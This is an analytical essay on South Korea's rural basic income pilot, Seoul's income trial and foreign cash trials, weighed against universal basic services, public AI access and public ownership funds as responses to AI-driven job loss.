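The clearest change is in population. *Population Trends in the Rural Basic Income Pilot Areas* (Shim and Kim, 2026), from the state-funded Korea Rural Economic Institute, compares the first ten pilot counties with other shrinking counties. The ten grew from 318,841 registered residents in September 2025, just before the government announced its first choices, to 334,547 in June 2026. The 33 counties that applied unsuccessfully shrank by 0.33%. They are a fairer comparison than the national average because they also applied for the money. But the government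 did not choose the pilot counties at random, so it may have picked ones with better prospects.

The timing still suggests that people moved for the payment. Three of the ten counties joined the list on 3 December 2025. About 500 adults a month had been moving to those three counties, and 2,647 moved there in December.

Many other shrinking counties handed out vouchers of their own in the same period, usually once. They attracted people only if newcomers could claim:

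| Counties | Number | Population change, September 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural pilot | 10 | +4.93% |
| One-off payment, newcomers eligible | 2 | +2.46% |
| One-off payment, existing residents only | 15 | −0.54% |
| No payment | 30 | −0.67% |

People evidently moved to the pilot counties to qualify for the vouchers. In the first seven counties, 86% of the population growth came within three months of the announcement, and there was hardly any in February, when the first vouchers arrived.

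It is less clear how many will stay. Goesan, which offered newcomers a single payment of 500,000 won, gained 2,675 residents in December and had lost a third of them by June. In the pilot counties, departures fell to 15% below their usual level, but anyone who leaves before the pilot ends in late 2027 gives up the vouchers. After that, these counties may lose newcomers as Goesan did.

Some of the newcomers may have changed their registered address without moving. Shim and Kim doubt that this was common, because people who registered just for the money would soon have moved their registration out again. That argument works for a one-off payment, but a monthly payment gives someone who lives in Daejeon a reason to stay registered at her parents' house in nearby Okcheon. Officials check that claimants live where they say they do, but nobody has measured how many false claims they miss.

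The National Assembly had worried that the pilot would simply draw people from neighbouring areas. Across the ten counties, 31% of the extra arrivals came from within 30 kilometres and 28% from more than 100 kilometres away. The worry is justified for Sinan, where 70% came from nearby, and Okcheon, where 61% did. But both are next to cities, and one of the pilot's aims is to move people from cities to the countryside.

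Reports also differ on how many of the newcomers are young. Edaily's *The Miracle of 150,000 Won a Month* (2026) reported that the young population grew by nearly 8% over a year, and Financial News now reports growth of 9.0% among people aged 19 to 34. Shim and Kim found that arrivals aged 65 and over increased fastest and arrivals in their thirties slowest. Both can be true because these counties have so few young adults that a small number of arrivals raises the total by a large percentage.

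### Spending and new shops

Residents of the 17 counties had spent 93.2% of their vouchers by the end of October. High spending was to be expected, because the vouchers expire after three months in towns and six months in rural townships. The figure also doesn't show that local shops sold more, because a family can buy its usual groceries with vouchers and spend the cash it saves online.

Asia Economy's *Yeoncheon County Sees Rural Basic Income Boost* (2026) reports a 436% rise in sales in the county's townships. Total sales are very unlikely to have grown fivefold, so the figure probably counts only payments in local currency. Card sales are a better measure, and Financial News reports that they grew faster in the pilot counties than in other shrinking areas.

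The agriculture ministry said in May that the number of local merchants in the ten counties had risen by 13.2%, according to Financial News' *Population and Consumption Rise Through Rural Basic Income* (2026). Many of the added merchants may be old shops that have started to take vouchers. iNews24's *North Jeolla's Rural Basic Income* (2026) reports that the number of participating shops in four North Jeolla counties rose by 469, but only 67 of them were new businesses. Of those, 26 opened in rural townships, where they may still matter a good deal to people who had nowhere nearby to eat or shop.

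Researchers are still studying the effects on household finances and community life. No results seem to be out yet on how much residents work, which is the most important question for a national basic income. Without waiting for these results, President Lee proposed in June, four months after the first payments, to make the scheme permanent and raise the amount.

### Seoul's top-up for low incomes

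Oh Se-hoon, a conservative, launched Seoul's trial as mayor in July 2022. The city first called it Safety Income, now calls it Stepping Stone Income, and describes it as a form of negative income tax. Households qualify if their income is no more than 85% of the official median for their size and their assets are no more than 326 million won (Park Yuna, *Seoul's income trial offers dignity, choice*, 2026). The city pays half the gap between a household's income and the income limit, so the payment falls by half of whatever the household earns.

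The city picked 484 households by lottery in 2022 and another 1,100 in 2023. The first group received payments for three years and the second for two. More than twice as many households serve as a comparison group.

Lee Jungmin, an economist at Seoul National University, presented the third-year results in December 2025. Recipients' total household income was 250,000 won a month higher than the comparison group's. But the labour supply of household heads was 11.4 percentage points lower on average, a large drop, according to a city press release, FOX21's *Welfare Solutions for Jobless Growth in the AI Era*. Total income seems to include the payment. If so, a household that received 500,000 won a month and ended up 250,000 won better off must have lost 250,000 won in earnings or other benefits.

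The city had given a more positive account a year earlier, in October 2024, when *Seoul's income initiative boosts welfare exits, earned income* announced that more people were leaving welfare and that continuing recipients were earning more. Without a comparison group, such figures are weak evidence that the payments helped, because some poor households find better work in any given year.

Experts still disagree about the results. Asia Economy's *Nobel Laureate Robinson* (2025) reports that at the December forum, Kim Yubin of the Korea Labor Institute said the scheme was unlikely to reduce labour supply, but wanted the city to add work incentives. The trial's registration, *Performance Evaluation of the Seoul Safety Income Project (SSIP)*, gives an end date of 31 December 2026, so fuller results may follow.

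### The United States, Germany and Finland

The strongest American evidence comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund. Starting in 2020, it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering surveys. The people who received $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower in the first version of the results, released in 2024.

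Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, who ran the study, call this a "moderate labor supply effect" and find no other productive activity that offsets it. Asia Economy reports that recipients mostly used the time for leisure and did not get better jobs. The study provides little evidence for the argument, often made by supporters of basic income, that cash lets people retrain or hold out for a better job.

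The German pilot looks more favourable. Jürgen Schupp, who led the research, described its design in the Seoul Metropolitan Government's *2022 Seoul International Forum on Safety Income* (2022). Two million people applied, and private donors funded payments of 1,200 euros a month to 122 of them for three years from 2021. The researchers compared them with 1,380 similar people who received no payments. People in both groups were aged 21 to 40, lived alone, had middling incomes and received no welfare benefits. The results, published in April 2025, showed that recipients still worked about 40 hours a week on average, as many as the comparison group, and changed jobs more often.

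But 122 people is a small sample. If weekly hours vary by about 12 from one person to the next, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly two hours either way. The German trial could therefore have missed a drop as large as the American one, though it does rule out large numbers of recipients giving up work.

In the best-known trial, Finland's government gave 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 an unconditional 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018, and compared them with about 173,000 others on unemployment benefit. It chose the recipients at random and the law required them to take part, so the results do not depend on who volunteered.

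In the first year, both groups worked about 50 days. In the second, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. However, the government had started cutting benefits for unemployed people who did too little to find work. Heikki Hiilamo, a Finnish professor who spoke at the same forum as Schupp, said this made it impossible to isolate the effect of the basic income in that year.

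Lee, then governor of Gyeonggi, drew a much stronger conclusion from the final report when it came out in 2020. Lim's *Lee Jae-myung "Basic Income Improves Quality of Life"* (2020) quotes him as saying that the report "directly overturns" the conservative claim that welfare makes people lazy. The trial counts against that claim, at least for this group, because recipients did not work less. But six extra days of work, in a year whose results are hard to interpret, are poor evidence for his further claim that basic income makes people keener to work.

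### Why the findings on work differ

A payment can affect work in two ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford to work less. It can also change how much they gain from working, depending on whether they lose some of it when they earn more. The trials combined these effects differently:

| Trial | Extra money for someone without a job | Payment lost as earnings rise | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
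| Finland | None; it replaced a benefit of the same size | None | No change in the first year, about six more days in the second |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month | None | One to two hours a week less |
| Germany | 1,200 euros a month | None | No clear change |
| Seoul | Up to half the threshold | Half of each won earned | Household heads' labour supply 11.4 points lower |

In Finland's trial, recipients who stayed unemployed were no richer than before, but those who found a job could keep the payment on top of their wages. This did not lead many more of them to take jobs in the first year, which suggests that financial incentives were not the main obstacle to work. Hiilamo attributes the result to deeper causes of long-term unemployment that money alone could not overcome.

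OpenResearch's payments made people richer without changing what they gained from an extra hour of work, and they worked a little less. Seoul's payments also made people richer, but they shrank as earnings rose, so most recipients gained less from an extra hour of work. A larger drop in work there is therefore not surprising. The exception is people who would otherwise have received the livelihood benefit, which falls even faster as earnings rise, so Seoul's payments let them keep more of what they earned.

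The trials' recipients also differed. Those in Germany were young and mostly in steady work, with careers to protect. Seoul chose poor households, where poor health or caring for an elderly parent may already make work difficult and a modest payment may be enough to lead someone to work less. The results therefore do not support a single estimate of how much basic income reduces work. Broadly, most people keep working, and they cut back more when earning reduces their payment.

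### Spending, health and wellbeing

Recipients mostly used the money sensibly. Asia Economy reports that those in Seoul spent more on essentials such as food and transport. American recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on food, rent and transport. German recipients, who were better off to begin with, saved a good part of the money.

The effects on wellbeing are positive but may not last. Vivalt and colleagues found that American recipients reported higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Recipients in Seoul still had better mental health and nutrition in the third-year results. German recipients were more satisfied with their lives. Finnish recipients reported less stress and depression and more confidence in the future, but few people in the comparison group answered that survey, and nobody had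 asked the same questions before the trial began.

The difference may arise because a payment helps most when it relieves a serious worry about money, or because people get used to a higher income. The trials cannot settle this, because they measured wellbeing in different ways. Abigail Davis, a British researcher whom Park Yuna interviewed about Seoul's scheme, suggests asking recipients before, during and after the payments what they are going without. A survey in which people only rate their happiness from 0 to 10 would not show that a mother had stopped skipping meals.

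### From a trial to a national basic income

Recipients in all these trials knew that the payments would end. A 30-year-old electrician would be rash to give up his trade for three years of payments, so a trial may underestimate how much less people would work if the money were permanent. It could also overestimate the drop, because someone who had been planning a few months off would take them while the money lasted. The rural pilot's results are uncertain for the same reason, since a couple might rent a house in Yeongyang for two years but only buy one if they expected the vouchers to continue.

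Trials also leave out the taxes that would pay for a national scheme. A nurse who wins a place in a trial gains the full payment of, say, 300,000 won a month. If the whole country got the payment, she might pay 300,000 won more in tax and be no better off, and she would keep less of her overtime pay. Seoul's trial may therefore be a better guide to a large basic income than the American one, even though its founders meant it as an alternative to basic income. Seoul's formula leaves poorer people with about the same reward for work as a basic income funded by a 50% tax on earnings would. A smaller basic income would need a lower tax and should discourage work less.

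President Lee was also asking about a future in which AI has taken many of the jobs, whereas the trials took place in economies where most people who wanted work could find it. If a cashier in Texas cuts her hours, the shop may struggle to replace her, and the economy produces a little less. In a town with 100 applicants for every 60 jobs, someone who stops looking makes it easier for another applicant to find work. The main objection to basic income, that people work less, would then be much weaker.

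The improvements in wellbeing might not carry over to an AI economy either. Most German recipients had a job and colleagues as well as the money. A translator who has lost her profession to AI may worry less about rent if she gets a payment, but still miss being good at something people need. Finland's trial comes closest to her situation, since all its recipients were unemployed when it began, but they lived in a country where most other people had work.

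### A trial for people who lose work to AI

A more useful trial would enrol people whose jobs AI threatens, such as translators, junior programmers and call-centre staff, while they are still employed. Researchers would then know what each person had earned and how they had felt about their work. The trial should also include recent graduates who cannot find a first job, because much of the damage in South Korea so far seems to be in hiring.

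Such a trial would need several groups. One could receive an unconditional payment, and another the same amount in return for doing something useful for the community. A third could receive wage insurance, which would not cover the graduates, and a fourth nothing extra. Some participants should be guaranteed support for ten years or more, to show whether people behave differently when it will not end soon.

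Besides hours worked, researchers would want to record how long people take to find another job, what it pays compared with the old one and whether AI threatens it too. They should ask about debt, health, care for relatives and whether people feel useful. To learn what happens when jobs are scarce, they could pay everyone in a few towns that depend on call centres and compare total employment, wages and rents with similar towns. The rural pilot already pays whole communities, but the government chose places that were losing people, and AI had little to do with it.

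Such a trial need not be expensive. If 60% of the comparison group have jobs, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in employment. Paying 1,500 people 300,000 won a month for three years would cost 16.2 billion won, about 3% of what the rural pilot had paid out by October. The health ministry could begin with its planned participation income, dropping the condition for a randomly chosen half of the recipients to test whether unconditional cash discourages young Koreans from working.

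## Basic services: housing, education, transport and health care

The trials gave people money, but none tested whether recipients would have gained more if the state had spent the same sum on homes, buses or clinics. According to Kim Yong-beom, Hassabis said more about providing such services than about giving cash.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "universal basic services" comes from University College London. Portes, Reed and Percy (2017), in *Social prosperity for the future*, started with what Britain already offers everyone: health care, education, and legal and democratic services. They proposed to add four more:

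- Shelter: 1.5 million new social homes at zero rent, for people in need.
- Food: a third of the meals of the 2.2 million households that struggle to afford enough.
- Transport: free local buses for everyone.
- Information: a basic mobile phone, home internet and a television licence for everyone.

They put the cost of these four at about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of Britain's GDP.

One of the three, Andrew Percy, then refined the idea with Anna Coote of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank. *Universal Basic Services* (Coote, Kasliwal and Percy, 2019) defines services as collective activities that serve the public interest. "Basic" means enough to meet people's needs, not the bare minimum. "Universal" means that everyone is entitled to what they need, regardless of ability to pay, so a hospital counts as universal even though most people aren't using it at any given time.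 The state has to fund the services, set standards and make sure everyone has access, but it doesn't have to run them itself.

The Japanese version leaves most housing to the market. Ide, who presents his programme as an alternative to basic income, would make university, nursing care and support for disabled people free, and cut patients' share of their medical bills from 30% to 20%. But his programme also includes two cash payments: a housing allowance of 20,000 yen a month for a fifth of households, and 50,000 yen a month for the unemployed.

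### The case for services

The main argument for basic services is that they work as insurance for people whose needs differ enormously, while an equal payment ignores those differences. Ide calculates that if Japan repeated its one-off 13 trillion yen pandemic payment every year, a mother with one child would receive 200,000 yen a year. Tuition for a degree costs about 4 million yen, so she would have to save every payment for 20 years. Free university is much cheaper for the state than a payment large enough to cover tuition, because few people are students in any given year. The same applies to heart surgery. Portes argues that a basic income in Britain would not deal with disability or housing, the two most expensive and difficult parts of the welfare system.

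Supporters of services also worry about prices. A town needs only one network of water pipes, so whoever owns it has no competitor. Gough (2020) argues in *The Case for Universal Basic Services* that unregulated companies without competitors can charge more than many people can afford. Giving residents cash does not create competition, and may just let the owner charge more. A government that buys for everyone, however, can refuse to pay a high price.

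Health care may be the best example. Coote and colleagues cite health spending of £6,311 a head in the United States, where markets play a large role, and £2,777 in Britain. Americans nevertheless died 2.6 years younger on average. Diet, guns and car crashes also affect lifespans, so the gap in spending is better evidence than the gap in lifespans. A government could also regulate prices and give people cash.

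If a city cannot add homes, tenants with more money may bid up rents on the existing ones.

Two statistics that supporters often use are a good argument for spending tax money on everyone, but not for choosing services over cash. Gough reports that public services in 27 rich countries were worth 76% of the after-tax income of the poorest fifth of people and 14% of the richest fifth's. The richest fifth in such countries typically have five or six times as much income, so both groups received services worth about the same amount of money. An equal cash payment would produce the same pattern.

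Portes and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that their services "always deliver greater value" than cash. They calculate that someone in the poorest tenth who used all four would save about £126 a week, while the same budget in cash would give each Briton only about £12. But most of the £126 comes from free homes and meals, which would go to people in need, whereas the cash would go to everyone. The information service offers the fairest comparison because everyone would get that too. It would be worth £5.43 a week to a poor user, less than the £5.88 they would get in cash.

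### The case for cash

Cash lets people choose how to meet their own needs. Coote (2018) reports in *Universal basic income* that Simon Duffy, a British supporter of basic income, has criticised collective services as paternalist and elitist. Coote replies that people do not have equal power in the marketplace. That is true, but lack of money is a large part of the reason, and a basic income would reduce it.

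Gough accepts that officials or academics might claim to know what other people need. He suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and makes recommendations. Ireland's assembly led to the referendum that legalised abortion. But abortion was a single question, and the people who run a public service have to settle thousands of small ones every year, such as whether the last bus should leave at ten or eleven.

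Cash is also easier to administer. A basic income office has to know who people are and where to send the money. Coote and colleagues acknowledge that access to a service depends on need, so somebody has to judge who needs what. This is hardly a problem for buses, which anyone can board, but officials have to assess applicants for public housing and home care, and people may wait for years.

Some needs don't fit any service. A cleaner may have to replace a broken washing machine or cross the country for her father's funeral. Gough observes that more education doesn't immediately help someone who needs food. That is a reason to provide several services, but also to give people some money, which they can spend on either food or education.

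In Citizen Network's *Basic Income or Basic Services*, Duffy argues that politicians find it hard to cut what everyone receives, whether it is cash or a service. He points out that Britain's pensions, which are cash, have survived as well as its National Health Service, while means-tested benefits and social care have suffered. His argument seems right, and it removes one reason Coote's supporters might give for preferring services, which is that a hostile government would find them harder to cut.

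Supporters of basic income and supporters of basic services disagree less than they seem to. Portes and colleagues call cash and services complementary, and they costed a version of their plan that included £20 a week for everyone. *Towards a Sustainable Welfare State* (Coote, 2021) calls them "two sides of the same coin" and proposes combining services with a guaranteed minimum income. The remaining dispute is over which should get additional public money.

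### A tenant and 150,000 won

The choice matters most in housing. Suppose a district of Seoul has 1,000 tenants, who each pay 800,000 won a month in rent, and no land where private builders can add flats. If the government gives each tenant 150,000 won a month, as in the rural pilot, it spends 150 million won a month.

If rents stay the same, every tenant is 150,000 won better off. But other people want these flats, and under a national scheme they have the extra money too. The gain depends on how much of it they all offer to landlords:

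tenant's gain = payment − rise in rent

If competition raises rents by a third of the payment, each tenant keeps 100,000 won, but if rents rise by the full amount, landlords receive the entire payment.

The government could instead spend the 150 million won on public rental homes. If each home costs 800,000 won a month in interest and upkeep and the tenant pays half, the government pays the other 400,000 won and can afford 375 homes.

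| Use of 150 million won a month | Tenants who gain | Gain per tenant (won) | Extra rent for landlords (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, rents unchanged | 1,000 | 150,000 | None |
| Cash, a third absorbed by rents | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Cash, all absorbed by rents | None | None | 150 million |
| Public rental homes | 375 | 400,000 | None |

Public homes keep landlords from capturing the subsidy, but 625 tenants get nothing directly. If the state, like private builders, can't build, it has to buy existing flats, and those tenants face as much competition for homes as before. If it owns a site that private builders can't use, such as an old government office, it can add 375 homes to the district, and rents should fall for the other tenants too. The case for public housing is therefore much stronger when the state can add homes.

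Cash can also arrive next month, while a block of flats takes years to build, and tenants can take it to a cheaper city. Because people can move, a national payment would probably raise rents most in places like Seoul and very little in counties with empty houses. The trials provide little evidence of the size of this effect, because 1,000 recipients across two American states are too few to affect rents.

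Lee's 2022 plan would have partly addressed this problem. Yang (2025), a Canadian advocate of basic income, notes in *South Korea's UBI President is a Green Light* that the plan would have drawn on taxes on land and carbon. A landlord who raised the rent because of the payment would have returned some of the money through the land tax.

### The four services in South Korea

South Korea already provides much of what Hassabis is said to have suggested, though very unevenly.

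Health care is the closest to a universal service. Almost everyone has national health insurance, and a separate programme covers the poorest. But the insurer estimated that it paid only about 65% of total medical costs in 2023, with patients or their private insurers paying the rest. An annual ceiling limits what people pay for insured treatment, but it doesn't apply to treatment the insurance doesn't cover. Families often hire a private carer for a relative in hospital.

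School is free until the end of high school, but parents spend heavily on private lessons. Statistics Korea's survey estimated that they spent 29.2 trillion won in 2024, when about 80% of pupils took lessons. That is about 565,000 won per resident, more than twice the 250,000 won a year that Lee's 2022 pledge would have paid at first. Free tutoring might not save parents much, because they buy lessons largely to get their children ahead of others in competing for the best universities. If every child received two free hours, an ambitious family might buy a third hour. University is a more straightforward expense. Private universities, which most students attend, charged an average of about 8 million won a year in 2025, before scholarships.

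The large cities plan bus routes and subsidise the companies that run them, and people aged 65 and over ride the metro free. The national K-Pass, which began in May 2024, at first refunded 20% of fares to most adults who travelled at least 15 times a month, 30% to young adults and 53% to people on low incomes. Cheongsong, one of the two rural counties that Lee visited in October, has had free buses for everyone since January 2023. People in areas with few buses still have to pay for a car.

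The state does least in housing. Public rental homes make up less than a tenth of all homes, and a means-tested benefit helps poor tenants pay rent. Most other people buy or rent on the market. Many tenants pay *jeonse*, a very large deposit that the landlord returns at the end of the lease, and they often borrow to raise it.

Guaranteeing all four services would therefore mean extending existing systems in health care, education and transport, and building something close to a new system in housing.

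### Services in Lee's basic society

Lee had promised both income and services before his exchange with Hassabis in Seoul, so the two men's positions were not simply income against services. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Unveils Vision for Basic Society* reports that in May 2025, shortly before his election, Lee pledged that the state and society would take responsibility for housing, health care, other care, education and public services. He promised travel passes in cities, on-demand transport in the countryside, more support for early education, and care that lets people stay in their own homes. He was vaguer about housing, offering "a wide range of diverse housing types".

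The income part of the plan was narrower. It included larger child allowances, a savings scheme for young people, wider employment insurance and the rural basic income, but no payment to the whole population. According to Yang, the Basic Income Korea Network, which advised Lee on his early schemes, describes the basic society as basic income combined with universal basic services.

His government also knew the British research. In November 2025 the state-funded Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs co-hosted a conference in Ulsan where Gough and Coote gave a keynote on universal basic services. The programme, *Decentralisation and the Basic Society* (2025), lists separate sessions on medical care, housing and care, but only one on income support. In his message, Park Ju-min, the lawmaker who later urged the Assembly to speed up the framework bill, described the basic society as one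 that guarantees everyone basic services. The institute's president, Shin Young-seok, warned against reading "basic" as a bare minimum, and Coote and Percy don't use the word that way either.

When Hassabis brought up services five months later, he was describing a large part of the programme of his host, Lee, though the two men might have divided a budget differently.

### Access to AI as a basic service

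In July 2026 the government added AI access, which was not on Hassabis's reported list of services. *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Kim Yong-beom called on the state to make sure no citizen is left without AI. He contrasted this with welfare payments: "If cash helps people consume, computing helps them produce."

The "AI for All" project, which Lee announced in San Francisco, will give everyone a general chatbot and an AI agent for public services. The agent should find benefits that a person qualifies for, check the conditions and submit the application. From 2027, the science ministry wants to develop these into personal assistants that help with money, study and retirement planning.

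Ahn (2026), in *'AI for All': Beta in September, Service in December*, gives the terms for the companies. They must make essential functions free and unlimited, but can sell advanced features or carry advertising. At least half of the AI they use must be Korean, and they can use foreign models only for tasks that Korean ones do badly. The state supplies up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026, about one for every 100,000 residents, so the companies will need many more if the service becomes popular.

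The ministry chose groups led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. Their services are due to launch on 15 December, according to Kim Dong-won (2026) in *SKT by Phone, Kakao by KakaoTalk, KT by TV*. SK Telecom will offer its service through calls and texts, Kakao will use its messaging app, and KT will use television and property and shopping information. SK Telecom's service could help an older person who has never used a chatbot but can make a phone call.

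It is less clear who will pay in the long run. Bahk reports that companies must keep the essential functions free after the state's computing runs out. Han (2026) reports in *Can AI be a public utility?* that the government plans to cover nationwide operating costs from 2027. If a later government stopped paying, the companies would have good reason to make the free version worse and the paid one better.

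The service is universal, as Coote and Percy's definition requires, and the definition allows private companies to provide it. Whether it is "basic" depends on its quality, because a basic service has to be sufficient. Officials compare access to AI with knowing the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, but unlike the alphabet, AI varies in quality, and a job applicant with the free chatbot may be competing against someone who pays for a much better American model. The science ministry's own target for 2026 was a Korean model among the world's top ten, as Jeong (2026) reports in *All-Out Effort on Three Mega Projects*.

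Privacy is another concern, since people may tell an assistant about their debts or illnesses. The companies will hold the data and are responsible for leaks, although the ministry says it will watch closely how they use it.

The larger problem is Kim's comparison with cash. A translator who has lost her work to AI will not regain it by getting free AI from the government, particularly if her former clients have it too. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Haggard (2026) argues that a government can decide to provide access, but whether people gain will depend on how AI affects their work. Free AI may help a shopkeeper with her accounts or a student with his essays, but they cannot use it to pay rent.

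The public-service agent could matter more than the chatbot. Many people miss out on benefits because they don't know about them or find the forms too difficult. If an agent can claim a housing benefit for them in two minutes, means-tested support becomes easier to use. Universal cash payments then lose some of their advantage in simplicity, though means tests would still have their other drawbacks.

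### When AI makes services cheaper

In 2021 Ide rejected the idea that AI would take people's jobs, which is one of the usual arguments for basic income. He wrote that the mainstream view was that total employment would not change. That view is much harder to defend now that models complete tasks that take skilled people several days. But his case for services didn't depend on it, since people without jobs still need health care, though they also need money for food.

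AI could also change the case for free services by making some services very cheap. A family in Seoul might spend 400,000 won a month on tutoring. If an AI tutor does the same job for 20,000 won, the state can easily offer it to every child, but it has less need to, because most families could afford the tutor themselves and even a small basic income would cover it for the rest. An exception would be a market in which one or two companies controlled the best AI tutors and kept the price high. Gough's argument about monopolies would then apply to AI as it does to water.

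A chatbot can remind a grandmother to take her pills, but it cannot lift her out of the bath, and robots that can do so safely and cheaply may take much longer to arrive. If AI raises pay in other jobs, families will have to pay carers more to keep them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's time, while their wages rise with everyone else's. If AI instead destroys office jobs, more people will look for work as carers, and their pay may fall. Care would then be cheaper, but many carers would be poor. The state would have a reason to fund care in both cases, to help families in the first and to support decent wages in the second.

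Health care combines both situations, because AI can read a scan but a nurse still has to change a dressing. Three days after Lee met Hassabis, the health ministry held its *First Expert Policy Meeting on AI Basic Medical Care* (2026). Cheaper diagnosis would help most in rural areas with few doctors, if patients could then reach someone to treat them.

AI will not create more land in Seoul, so if it makes the country richer, people will have more money to bid for the same sites, and the family could lose what it saves on tutoring to higher rent. But people who no longer commute to an office have less reason to live near one, and some might move to a county like Yeongyang if it had a clinic and a reliable bus. In that case, better services in the countryside would also make housing in Seoul cheaper.

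## What "principles of capital markets" could mean

Asia Economy reports only that Hassabis mentioned having the state provide services "while incorporating principles of capital markets". Nobody has confirmed that he used this phrase or explained what he meant by it. It could plausibly mean at least three things.

Suppose a government wants to guarantee everyone in a rural county access to a clinic. It could let patients choose between rival clinics and pay whichever one they pick. It could ask private investors to build a clinic and then rent it from them for 20 years. Or it could buy shares in profitable companies and use the dividends to pay the doctors. It could do any one of these without the others.

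### Choice between competing providers

If Hassabis meant competition, the state would pay for a service but let people choose who provides it, often by giving them a voucher. South Korea's long-term care insurance has worked roughly like this since 2008. When officials decide that an 80-year-old man needs help at home, his family picks an agency, usually a private one. If a visit costs 50,000 won, the insurance normally pays 42,500 and the family pays the rest. If the agency sends careless staff, the family can switch to a competitor.

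Sweden has used the same principle in schools since 1992. Local governments pay independent schools for each pupil they attract, and the schools cannot charge fees on top. These schools now teach about 16% of pupils of compulsory school age and about 30% of those in upper secondary school. Companies run many of them, and the largest company, AcadeMedia, is listed on the Stockholm stock exchange, so capital markets play a part in Swedish education.

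The main objection is that competition rewards providers for choosing easy customers. If every pupil brings in 10 million won a year, a school does better with children who need little help. Pupils who stay at an unpopular school can also suffer. If 20 out of 200 leave, the school loses 200 million won but still needs nearly as many teachers.

Supporters reply that the state can pay more for pupils who need extra help and make popular schools choose applicants by lottery. These rules deal with much of the problem in cities, but vouchers do little where there is only one provider. A patient in Yeongyang who dislikes the local clinic may have to drive for an hour to find another.

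### Private money for public services

Hassabis could also have meant that investors should pay up front for homes, railways or hospitals. The state or the users would then repay them over decades. A government can start building sooner this way, but it still has to find the money eventually.

Seoul's Metro Line 9, which opened in 2009, shows how this can go wrong. Private investors helped pay for the first section, and the city guaranteed them a minimum revenue. In 2012 the operator announced that it would raise the basic fare from 1,050 won to 1,550 won, but the city refused. The following year the city brought in new investors, ended the revenue guarantee and took control of fares. It also let residents put a total of 100 billion won into a fund that lent to the line, so some passengers earned interest on those loans.

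The usual objection is that private money costs more, because a government can nearly always borrow at a lower rate than a company. Suppose a hospital costs 100 billion won to build. If the state borrows the money at 3%, it pays 3 billion won a year in interest, but it would pay 6 billion to investors who want a 6% return. Over 20 years the difference is 60 billion won, assuming the state repays the 100 billion at the end.

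Supporters reply that investors build more carefully with their own money and bear the loss if the work runs late or over budget. This could be worth 60 billion won on a complicated project, but only if the investors actually bear the loss. The owners of Line 9 had a guarantee against the most obvious risk, that too few people would ride it.

### Public ownership of companies

The last possibility is that the public should own part of the companies that profit from AI. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes two versions. Under "universal basic capital", the government gives people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government keeps the assets and decides how to use the returns. Someone in debt might quickly sell their own shares unless the law prevented it, but they couldn't sell their part of a state fund.

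Alaska has the best-known fund that pays citizens directly. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues. Since 1982 the fund has paid an annual dividend to nearly everyone, including children, who has lived in the state for a full calendar year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and $1,000 in 2025. It meets the usual definition of a basic income, though it is too small to live on.

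It also provides evidence that short trials cannot, because Alaskans expect the payments to continue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no clear effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A much larger payment could have a stronger effect.

Norway's fund is far larger, but it pays citizens nothing directly. At the end of 2024 it held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or 3.5 million kroner (over $300,000) per Norwegian. The government may spend roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year. That money covers between a fifth and a quarter of the ordinary budget. Norwegians benefit from the hospitals and pensions it helps fund, and they pay less tax than they otherwise would.

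If Hassabis was describing a way to pay for housing and health care, Norway is therefore a closer match than Alaska. But a fund can pay for both services and dividends, as Alaska's does. It holds more than $100,000 per resident, yet the 2025 dividend was $1,000, mainly because most of the money the state withdraws each year now pays for schools and other services. Alaskan politicians argue every year about how to divide the money. South Korea would probably have the same argument if it set up a fund without deciding in advance what the returns were for.

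### Lee's 30% of a Korean Nvidia

Lee had been thinking about public ownership for at least a year before he met Hassabis. In a video released on 2 March 2025, when he led the opposition, he imagined a Korean company like Nvidia with 30% of its shares in public hands. The Asia Business Daily's *If a company like Nvidia emerges* quotes him as saying "we might not have to rely so much on taxes". He also suggested that citizens could take part in solar and wind power and share the income. He thought the money saved on imported fuel could cover a good part of people's living costs.

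An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose the company is worth 1,000 trillion won, the public owns 30% of it, and the state pays out 3% of the value of its shares each year to 52 million people:

1,000 trillion × 30% × 3% = 9 trillion won a year

9 trillion ÷ 52 million ≈ 173,000 won each a year

That is about 14,400 won a month, enough for a couple of lunches. It would replace very little tax revenue, since 9 trillion won is about 1% of the government's 2027 budget.

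This calculation may be unfair to Lee, because the real Nvidia is worth much more than 1,000 trillion won. Its market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, or around 6,600 trillion won at recent exchange rates. Under the same assumptions, a 30% stake would pay each person about 1.15 million won a year. That would be a substantial sum for a family of four, but it is less per person than residents of the rural pilot counties already receive.

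Paying everyone in the country the pilot's 150,000 won a month would cost the state 93.6 trillion won a year. A fund that paid out 3% a year would need about 3,120 trillion won to cover that, more than South Korea's GDP in 2025. If the government saved 50 trillion won a year and earned 5% after inflation, building the fund would take about 29 years, whereas Hassabis expects AGI by about 2030.

The 3% is also high for a single company, because fast-growing firms usually reinvest most of their profits. The fund would have to sell some shares each year to raise the rest.

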